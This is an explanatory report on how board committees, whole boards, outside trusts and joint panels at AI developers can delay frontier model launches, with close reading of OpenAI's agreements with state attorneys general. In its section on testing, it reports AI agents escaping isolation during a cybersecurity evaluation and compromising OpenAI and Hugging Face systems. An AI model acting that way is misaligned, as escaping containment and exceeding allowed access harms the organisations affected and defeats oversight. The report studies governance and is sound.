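# Board safety committees with the power to delay frontier AI launches

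## How a frontier model launch is decided and what a board committee adds

A board safety committee is a group of company directors who oversee how the company handles the dangers of its products. At some AI developers, such a committee or a similar body can hold back a frontier model's launch, meaning its release to people outside the company. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability when it is built.

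The best documented case is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI formed it in 2024 and announced that September that it would become an independent oversight committee of the board. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and the committee, "along with the full board", can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Staff and managers do most of the work on a launch before directors see it, so what the committee adds depends on that work.

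### Boards, duties and OpenAI's two organisations

A board of directors has final authority over a corporation. It appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and leaves daily business to managers. A board committee is a smaller group of directors to whom the board assigns one area of work, such as auditing or safety. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty and to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own. In an ordinary company that mostly means serving the shareholders, and in a nonprofit it means serving the charitable purpose. An independent director is one who is not an employee or manager and whom the board judges free of compromising interests.

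OpenAI has two boards because it consists of two organisations. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the models. The letters stand for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside profit. This structure dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware (the two states' chief law officers) let OpenAI restructure on conditions. In outline:

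> OpenAI Foundation's board → appoints and can remove → OpenAI Group PBC's directors → appoint and can dismiss → the chief executive → appoints → the staff Safety Advisory Group
>
> OpenAI Foundation's board → acts through → the Safety and Security Committee → oversees safety and security at → OpenAI Group PBC

The SSC is therefore part of the nonprofit, while the company launches the models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, the conditions require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The group also points out that nearly the same people sit on both boards, so the arrows in the first line largely connect the same directors.

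### From finished training to launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tests a model for severe risks and who then decides. Version 2, dated April 15, 2025, appears to be still in force in December 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, did not replace it. In announcing that document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August the company promised to "evolve" the framework, but no successor appears to have been published, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, still sorts its results by the framework's categories and levels.

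The text predates the restructuring, though, and doesn't account for there being two organisations, as *Not For Private Gain* notes. It is now unclear which organisation's board "the Board" refers to.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, is a useful example of the process because Astra was the first model the company placed at the framework's highest level of danger.

The process starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI tracks three: help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. The company is concerned with "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk of such harm through an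 existing route, and it needs adequate safeguards before launch. A model at Critical opens a new route with no ready precedent, and it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to launch it.

Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests with pass marks that OpenAI sets in advance. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Even so, the framework treats any single round of results as a lower bound on what the model can do. If the automated scores leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or an assessment by an outside firm.

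OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that those flaws had appeared in Astra's training data, so it built a new set of 20 recent ones, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led sessions, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

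Outside testing produced more mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, reports that the security firm Irregular saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still rated the model Critical, which was the cautious reading of the evidence. The rating is a judgement because, under the framework, test scores inform the finding but "holistic judgment" on all the evidence settles it.

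The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, makes that judgement first. It receives the test results in a Capabilities Report and can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report follows, which lists the ways the launch could cause severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend launch, request more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose changes. Under the framework, its recommendations should be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

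The Safety Advisory Group advises on launches but cannot stop them. Its advice goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person decides whether to launch and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. It can decide without the group, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". OpenAI says the internal Safeguards Report for Astra informed both the group's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

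The framework brings in the board only after that. The SSC "will be given visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports from leadership, but only the full board may reverse a decision or impose a different course. Read literally, the framework does not require a launch to wait for the committee's review. The 2024 announcement went further by giving the committee a share in a power to delay launches, and the 2025 agreements with the attorneys general went further again.

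Delaying a launch is different in practice from reversing one. OpenAI can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but outsiders will already have used it. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall them.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the directors did in Astra's case. OpenAI wrote on August 18 and September 1 about slowing the model's development, and on September 1 it also wrote about delaying parts of the release. It did not mention the board or the committee either time.

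### Launch, internal use, training and testing

A launch is one of several points at which somebody could say stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. For anyone designing a committee it helps to split research again, which gives four activities:

- A public launch gives people outside the company access to the model.
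- Internal use puts the model to work for the company's own staff, for example as a coding agent.
- Continued training makes the model, or its successor, more capable.
- A risky test runs the model with some protections removed, to find out what it can do.

A power over launches covers only the first of these, and management keeps control of the other three. The events of 2026 suggest that this limit matters in practice.

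The year's most serious incident at OpenAI happened during a test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The important decisions were whether to run the test, how to monitor it and when to end it. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff traced suspicious behaviour by the agents to the evaluation on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop it, the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. A committee that could only delay launches would have had no decision to make on any of those dates. It might have used its power indirectly, by refusing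 to clear the next launch until the company tested more safely, but such pressure mostly works after something has gone wrong.

Training raises the same difficulty. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The company restarted that run on August 28, six days before it launched Astra, and says the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of the model. So OpenAI decided to build a stronger model before it launched Astra, and that decision was separate from the launch decision.

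It was also contested. The Preparedness Framework tells OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain objects that the update never came and that the company improvised its protections. OpenAI says it set new safety and security requirements first and restarted the run once they were in place. There is a case for having someone other than management decide whether requirements drawn up during an emergency count as "specified", but a power over launches does not give anyone else that role. OpenAI has since moved towards a formal check at this point. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before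 continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said a framework for this was in progress.

Internal use is easy to overlook because no customer is involved. The company's engineers, however, give these models access to code, credentials and computing power. For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment test that the model had to pass before internal use, then a period of restricted access before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. (Alignment means that the model behaves as its developers intend.)

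The limits of a power to delay launches are clearest in the self-improvement category. A model can speed up AI research inside the laboratory whether or not the public ever gets access. The framework requires adequate safeguards before the launch of any model at High, but the only specific measure it lists for self-improvement at that level is stronger security controls. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that Astra's successor reached that level in November. Holding back such a model would keep it from customers while OpenAI's researchers continued to use it.

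The SSC's powers depend on the exact terms of the 2025 agreements. These make it responsible for overseeing safety practices in "model development and deployment", which covers more than launches.

### The case for a committee and the case against

The argument for a board committee starts from how OpenAI decides on a launch. Everyone in the process before the board is either the chief executive or someone the chief executive can remove. These people also feel the effects of delay. OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments after the Hugging Face incident had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

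Competition could easily sway some of the judgements that the framework leaves to managers. For instance, if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first assess that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. An outside director's income does not depend on shipping the product. A director of the Foundation also owes a legal duty to the mission, while a manager mainly has targets to meet. On this view, the committee is worth having even if it knows less than the staff, because its members can refuse a launch without risking a career at the company.

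The argument against is that the committee has too little time and knowledge to refuse well. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. They get their information mostly from the managers whose decisions they review, since company leadership briefs them under the 2024 announcement and supplies the reports under the framework. They can demand more information, but they have to know what to ask for.

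The short timeline also makes board review harder. OpenAI first determined on August 7 that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, and it launched the model 27 days later. The remaining capability tests, the new safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group's advice and management's decision all had to fit into that period, along with any review by the directors, who also have other jobs.

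## Choosing which body holds the power to delay

Developers have tried giving the power to delay a launch to four kinds of body other than management: a committee of the board, the whole board, an outside trust that appoints directors, and a joint body of two companies. How much power the body has in practice depends largely on whether it reviews the launch beforehand or afterward, and on whether anyone can launch without its approval.

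| Where the power sits | Example | Who decides on an ordinary launch | What the body can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Management | Hold back a launch over safety concerns |
| Board committee | NAVER's risk management committee | The board or the committee, on issues that staff raise | Make the final decision |
| Whole board | Anthropic's board | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Overrule or dismiss management; approve some Risk Reports |
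| Outside trust | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Elect directors; approve some Risk Reports; ask for outside review |
| Joint body | The Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board | The two companies | Review a model before release |

### A board committee: OpenAI and NAVER

A committee suits launch decisions because it is small enough to meet at short notice, which a schedule as tight as GPT-6 Astra's requires. Its members can also learn the subject over several launches, and staff who worry about a model know which directors to approach.

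The main drawback of a committee is that its authority comes from the board, which can usually change its members or remit and may side with management in a dispute. The committee in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has this weakness, since only the full board can reverse a launch decision. The 2025 agreements made the committee's authority more secure, because in them OpenAI made commitments to state officials as well as to itself.

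NAVER, a South Korean internet company that builds the HyperCLOVA X models, gives its committee a stronger role on paper. In the framework that NAVER (2024) published in June, an internal centre brought teams together to discuss risks, and a working group chose which issues to raise with the directors. The board, "or the risk management committee", then "makes the final decisions on the matter". By contrast, management decides first under OpenAI's framework.

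The 2024 framework also had a rule for when NAVER's decision-makers should hold back an AI system, and few developers have published one as plain. The framework sorted systems by purpose, general or special, and by how much they needed safety guardrails. If a general-purpose system had a high need for guardrails, the company was to "withhold deployment until additional safety measures are taken", and if a special-purpose system did, the company was not to deploy it at all.

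The weak point was the working group, made up of senior executives and department heads. The directors made the final decision only on questions that these managers chose to refer to them, so a risk that the group thought minor, or preferred not to raise, would never come before the committee.

NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, published on July 7, 2026, keeps the board at the top. Acting through the risk management committee, the board is "the final decision-making body" for the safety matters the framework covers. Below it are the AI Safety Center, which NAVER set up in March 2026, and the teams that run each service. NAVER now assesses services more than models, because it combines its own models with other companies' models in products such as a shopping agent.

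NAVER's new risk matrix omits the earlier instruction to withhold deployment. For the riskiest services, the new framework requires an impact assessment before launch and further safety evaluations afterwards, and NAVER says it uses evaluation results to determine whether a service meets its standards. The committee still has the final say, but it no longer has a written rule for when to refuse.

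There appears to be no public case of the committee ruling on a model. The best evidence of how it works comes from privacy. According to NAVER's integrated report for 2025, the chief privacy officer reports to the committee at least once every half-year, and more often if needed, while the working group meets every two months. The company also reviews high-risk uses of personal data before deciding whether to go ahead, and it accepts that stricter privacy standards may delay launches. This routine is reasonable for a risk that changes slowly, but a committee that had to rule on a frontier model within weeks would depend almost entirely on someone deciding to send it an extra report.

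### The whole board: Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives its board-level safety role to the full board, but the board has a limited part in launches. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, dated July 8, 2026, appears to be the one in force in December. Under that version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decisions. The officer is a staff member who carries out the policy and approves relevant development and deployment decisions.

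The policy centres on a document called a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers the models that the company has made public and some that it uses internally. It sets out the dangers, the protections and the reasons for going ahead. The procedure has four steps:

1. Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
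3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. They make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

So in the ordinary case the directors learn of a decision after management has made it.

The one exception is that the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report if what the policy calls a marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. In such an analysis, Anthropic argues that its systems are acceptable partly because other developers' systems create much of the same danger anyway. This approval right, which means an action may not go ahead without the holder's consent, is the closest Anthropic's policy comes to a board-level veto. It is sensible to single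 out this case because the claim that rivals are just as dangerous is convenient for a company in a race, and directors without a stake in the race are better placed to doubt it.

The exception may not apply often, though. It depends on whether the argument played a major or minor role, and the policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for judgement calls about the policy's meaning. The officer therefore has a large say in whether their own decision needs approval. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 rewrite, describes the trigger as a decision "partly based" on marginal risk, but the policy's actual threshold is higher.

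Timing is the bigger problem for anyone who wants a check on launches. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule and states that it will not publish one with each new model. When it launches a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. But on a literal reading, the approval rule covers only Risk Reports, so Anthropic could launch a model between two reports and have customers using it for months before the board had to vote on anything.

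The board does get a fair amount of information. Besides the Risk Reports, it receives:

- the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for improving the company's protections;
- quarterly updates on staff reports that Anthropic may have broken the policy, whether or not the company found them justified;
- prompt notice of any such report that proves justified and involves a material safety risk.

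At least one director must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. That lets staff reach a director without going through the officer, although the policy does not connect this channel to any particular launch.

The board could almost certainly still block a launch, because it can instruct the chief executive and dismiss one who refuses. In its published history of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2026) also says it clarified in April that the company remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit. Under the February 2026 version of the policy, the board also approves amendments, which the chief executive and the officer propose, after consulting the trust. But the directors have no routine occasion to object to a launch. To stop one, they would have to find out about it in time, put it on their agenda and overrule the chief executive.

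There appears to be no public case of Anthropic's board, as opposed to its management, holding back a launch. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, reports that Anthropic activated part of the policy in November. The policy leaves most decisions to the chief executive and the officer, so the activation alone is not evidence that the board acted.

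If the whole board holds the power to delay, nobody can question its authority, and there is no second body to disagree with it. Every director also shares the blame for a bad launch, so none can say that safety was the committee's responsibility. But a full board has to deal with revenue, hiring and fundraising at the same meetings, and boards often include executives who want the launch. Anthropic's directors had a crowded autumn in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company began the roadshow for its initial public offering (its first sale of shares to the public) on November 10, the day after it introduced two new models.

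### An outside trust: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

To counter commercial pressure on its board, Anthropic lets an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, choose some of the directors. When the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined the trust in July, Anthropic (2026) said that the trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. The trust appoints its own new members, so the chief executive cannot appoint allies to it.

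The trust's main power comes from a special class of shares. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, explains that these shares have no economic value but give the trust the right to elect a growing part of the seven-person board, and eventually a majority. Kahn does not say how many directors the trust has appointed so far. That number matters for judging the arrangement, because the other directors can outvote the trust's appointees until there are four of them.

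Even if the trustees elected a majority of the board, they would not control a launch, because directors use their own judgement and owe their duties to the company. The trust could decline to re-elect a director who had approved a dangerous model, and that prospect may make directors more careful. But this influence works over years, so it would do little to help trustees who objected to a launch planned for next week.

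The trust gained some faster tools in 2026. Anthropic's February policy gave it access to Risk Reports and the right to approve those that rely heavily on marginal risk. Version 3.2, released in April, requires that the trust receive regular briefings and allows it to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The trust must also approve the reviewers, whereas under the February version it was only consulted about them. The briefings cover model training, capability tests, protections and risk analyses, so trustees should hear about an important model before they receive the finished report.

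An outside review is useful, but it will rarely delay a launch. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may already have made their decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and says it may require this later. That would help the trust more than another briefing, because the trustees could read an independent opinion while they could still influence the decision.

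The trustees can also state their views publicly. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), an annual account of how the company is pursuing its mission, ends with a commentary from them. The trustees have few direct powers over launches, so the ability to embarrass the company could give them some influence.

A trustee who is formally independent of the company may later take a job there. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But a trustee who may later work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, and a waiting period between the two roles would remove the doubt. By October the trust had one empty seat and four members: Bernanke, the astrophysicist Christopher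 Stubbs, Richard Fontaine and the chair, Neil Buddy Shah.

The share sale will test the arrangement further. Critics were already questioning the structure in July (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*). Kahn reports that Anthropic also plans shares with extra votes for its founders, and that critics think these shares and the trust together would leave public shareholders little say. For safety, the concern is instead that a trust that can protect directors from impatient investors does not necessarily protect them from founders, who may be just as keen to launch.

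### A joint body: the Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI instead created a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board, to review models before release. Despite its name, it is not a board of directors. A joint panel is appealing when two companies can offer users the same model, as OpenAI and Microsoft could with GPT-4, because a committee at one company has no direct authority over the other's engineers, while a joint panel can in principle cover both companies.

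Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She was speaking at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a news report from that month, she did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she objected because the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) gives the same account and dates the testimony to May 7.

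Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness to help their case, but her testimony is measured, and her admission that the model was not especially dangerous makes it more believable. The low risk also makes the episode instructive, because people are most likely to skip a review when they feel sure of the result. Each time they do so without consequences, the review looks more optional.

A second way to bypass the panel is to say that a model doesn't need its review. Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition that Altman, the chief executive, had not been truthful about whether a new model had to go to the Deployment Safety Board. Musk's lawyers made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, they asked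 David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released that model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was a paid expert giving an opinion on assumed facts, so his answer supports the principle but is not evidence for the allegation.

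By Campbell's account, Microsoft went ahead with the model in India before the panel had done its work, so better experts or more independent members would have made no difference. The review needed to be a physical or legal precondition for launch. For instance, engineers could require a recorded clearance before switching on access, and a contract could forbid a partner to offer a model until the developer has that clearance. The rule would also have to cover small trials in a single country, which are easy to describe as something less than a launch.

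Somebody also has to tell the directors when a bypass happens, and the managers who allowed it may never do so. Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board until November 2023, testified on the same day as Campbell that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what the chief executive told them. She said the nonprofit structure depended on the organisation's leaders keeping the board informed. A joint panel makes it harder to keep directors informed, because a breach by one company's staff may look like the other company's problem.

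A partner that already has the model could bypass a board committee as easily as a joint panel, even if the committee has strong powers over its own company.

### How twelve developers' written policies compare

Most developers have not got as far as these four arrangements, judging by their published policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For board-level oversight, it reportedly gave OpenAI and NAVER 90% each, Anthropic 25%, and the other nine developers 10% or less.

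The gap between the best practice and the typical one was widest in governance. A company that matched the best score on every governance criterion would get 75%, while the median company got 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies can copy governance practices from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk are still under development. If that is right, most of the nine companies could improve their board oversight fairly quickly.

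Anthropic scored low on board oversight even though its overall score of 34% was the highest of the twelve. This is partly because the company has put its effort elsewhere. It scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, a role that most of the other frameworks do not mention. A capable risk officer may well catch more problems than a committee of part-time directors, but the officer still works inside the company that wants to launch.

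Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and they acknowledge that practice may not match written commitments. They also acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. OpenAI scored 90% although its framework does not let the committee overturn a launch. NAVER also scored 90%, for a committee with no known ruling on a model. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear across the frameworks who has the final decision or a veto, which is the most important information a framework could contain for choosing which body can delay a launch.

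The policies have changed since the study came out in December 2025. Anthropic was then using version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since rewritten to give the board and the trust their right to approve some Risk Reports. That right addresses a danger the study identified, that developers who measure their risks against one another's could all lower their standards together. NAVER has replaced the framework the study scored and dropped the instruction to withhold deployment. OpenAI's committee has also gained stronger powers, but they are in the 2025 agreements, not in the framework the study scored.

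### Fitting the body to the decision

For a company starting from nothing, a board committee is probably the best body to hold the power to delay individual launches, because it is the only one of the four that has legal authority within the company and is small enough to act within a few weeks. NAVER's working group suggests that the committee should be able to take up a launch that nobody has referred to it. OpenAI's two-organisation structure suggests that the committee also needs clear rights over the organisation that releases the model.

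The committee may want to delay a launch that the other directors favour, so a company should settle in advance whose view prevails. One workable rule is that a delay stands unless the full board votes to lift it and records its reasons. This lets the board overrule the committee but makes it uncomfortable to do so. If the committee instead has to persuade the board before a delay takes effect, the launch will go ahead if the board is undecided for even a few days.

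A trust is better suited to protecting the directors on a safety committee than to deciding whether to delay a launch. Trustees who control some board seats could make sure that a director who delays a profitable launch keeps their seat. There is no obvious reason why one company could not have both a trust, as Anthropic does, and a committee, as OpenAI does. The drawbacks would be more meetings and a greater chance that the members of each body assume the other is paying attention.

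A small company may not need a separate committee. If two of its five directors are founders, a committee of the other three would be most of the board, so it may be simpler to require the independent directors' consent for each frontier launch. Whichever body a company chooses, its contracts with partners should make that body's clearance a condition of the partners' launches too.

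## Putting the power to delay in writing

When OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the committee could make recommendations to the full board on "critical safety and security decisions" but could not stop a release. It had 90 days to review the company's safeguards (OpenAI, 2024). Seventeen months later, OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general that the committee could halt a release. The description of the committee's powers changed several times in between, and one change made the committee look weaker.

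### How the wording changed

On September 15, 2024, the nonprofit's directors set out the committee's authority in a unanimous written consent, a document that lets a board act without meeting. OpenAI announced the change publicly the next day, writing that the committee could delay a release "along with the full board". The phrase could mean that the committee and the board each hold the power, or that they hold it only jointly, in which case the committee could not delay a launch that the other directors wanted.

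The announcement also promised a single safety framework with clear criteria for launches, which the committee would approve. This could have mattered more than the power to delay, because whoever approves the criteria influences every launch, including those the committee never discusses. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has no step for committee approval. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes, and management decides on them.

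In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, written for a summit in Paris, gave the committee "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". Unlike the September announcement, this wording left out the full board. It also replaced "addressed" with "resolved", a slightly stricter word, since a company can address a concern by promising to work on it. These differences may not mean much, because the update was a short summary and its drafters may have been saving space. Two months later, the Preparedness Framework allowed the committee to review decisions but only the board to reverse them.

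The strongest wording came in October 2025, in OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). Under the memorandum, the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to require safety measures, up to halting a release. This wording implies that the committee already had this power. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirm authorities it already held (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

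If he is right, the consent of September 2024 gave the committee more power than OpenAI's framework disclosed seven months later. But the memorandum may overstate the committee's earlier power. Outsiders cannot tell, because OpenAI has not published the consent.

### Paragraph 8: the mission-only duty

Paragraphs 8 to 11 of the California memorandum cover the committee and its subject. They correspond to paragraphs 6 to 9 of Delaware's Statement of No Objection, according to Not For Private Gain's comparison. The only parties to the memorandum are the attorney general and the nonprofit, so it relies on the nonprofit, which controls the company, to carry out its requirements for the company.

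In May 2025 Not For Private Gain warned that the new company's directors would owe no overriding duty to the mission unless its certificate of incorporation, the founding document a company files with the state, created one. Paragraph 8 requires such a provision. On safety and security issues, it allows the directors to consider only the mission, not what stockholders stand to earn.

The company filed this provision. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) places it in Article III of the certificate. Under paragraph 7 of the memorandum, the company cannot amend Article III without the nonprofit's written approval.

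The duty stops a director from defending a launch by arguing that a delay would lose the company customers. It does not require caution, because a director may sincerely believe that an earlier launch brings humanity the benefits of artificial general intelligence sooner. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years and removed the last references to safety in the 2025 form. The tax filings do not define the directors' duty, since the memorandum relies on the mission in the nonprofit's certificate. Still, a one-sentence mission gives a director little guidance on a risky launch.

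The mission could also give directors a reason to consider money. The Foundation owned about 26% of the company after the restructuring, and it holds a warrant that gives it more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* raises the concern that these holdings could bias the committee towards speed. On a plain reading, paragraph 8 bars the company's directors from considering this interest, because the Foundation is a stockholder. But a director could present the same interest as a benefit to the mission, since a richer Foundation can give more to charity. A tighter clause would explicitly exclude the Foundation's financial gain.

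The duty also falls on the board, while under the Preparedness Framework the chief executive or a delegate decides on launches. Sam Altman, the chief executive, also sits on the company's board, so the duty covers him as a director. It is less clear that the duty covers a launch decision he makes as chief executive, and it may not cover a delegate who is not a director.

### Paragraph 9: the committee's place and its approval right

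Paragraph 9 puts three obligations on OpenAI:

- The committee must belong to the nonprofit, not to the company.
- It must have the authorities in the September 2024 consent, which include "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the nonprofit and its controlled affiliates in developing and deploying models.
- The nonprofit and the company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security.

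The nonprofit must promptly give the attorney general the contract and any material amendments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the first two obligations and calls the committee "a critical decision maker". The summary leaves out the contract, but Not For Private Gain finds the approval right in the Delaware Statement too.

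The contract is necessary because the committee is part of the nonprofit, while the company carries out the launches. The nonprofit's board can give its committee any authority it likes over the nonprofit, but that authority binds the company directly only if the company agrees to it.

The word "effective" is ambiguous. It could mean that the right must work in practice, which would be demanding, or that the committee has something equivalent to an approval right, such as a power to object that management always respects. The next words, "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", do not help much, because the public doesn't know what the practice was. If the committee used to review major launches and management waited for its answer, the contract should preserve that. If management only briefed the committee, a contract "consistent with" that practice could be very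 weak.

The memorandum also doesn't specify how the contract can end. Paragraph 13 requires the nonprofit's written consent to end a separate agreement, under which the company supplies the nonprofit with staff and other resources. Paragraph 9 has no such protection, so under the memorandum alone, the committee's right to approve launches is less secure than its access to staff and resources. The contract itself may contain a similar protection.

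### Paragraph 10: the chair

Paragraph 10 requires the committee's chair to be a director of the nonprofit and not of the company, and names Kolter as the first chair. It also requires the company to let the chair observe all meetings of its board and board committees. The chair receives the information the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they get on safety and security. Delaware's terms are the same.

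An observer can listen and perhaps speak, but has no vote. The right to information also depends on what managers tell the company's board. If managers don't tell the board about a failed test, paragraph 10 does not entitle the chair to hear about it, although the committee can still ask for reports under the Preparedness Framework.

### Paragraph 11: the power to halt a release

Paragraph 11 states the committee's power most plainly. The committee can require "mitigation measures", a term broad enough to include closer monitoring or a smaller group of first users. The most severe measure mentioned is halting the release of "models or AI systems". Including "AI systems" is useful because some dangers come from a product built around a model, such as an agent with access to a user's files, rather than from the model alone.

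Paragraph 11 lets the committee delay a release even when "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Without those words, management could argue that a model below the Preparedness Framework's High threshold has passed and that the committee has no grounds to object. The wording allows the committee to act on a danger that no test measures, or on doubts about the tests themselves. Delaware secured the same power in nearly the same words.

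The paragraph ends by requiring the nonprofit to give the attorney general "advance notice" of any material change to the committee's authority. Delaware's Department of Justice describes its right more generally, as advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

The attorney general gets notice of the change before it happens but has no right under this sentence to forbid it. The paragraph also sets no notice period, so a letter sent the day before might satisfy it. The California Attorney General obtained much firmer terms in paragraph 19 of the memorandum, which requires at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a material cut in the nonprofit's special share rights, or the relocation of either headquarters out of California. That notice must include all the material facts, and the attorney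 general can hire experts to review material transactions at the nonprofit's expense. Paragraph 19 does not cover changes to the committee's authority, such as removing its power to halt a release.

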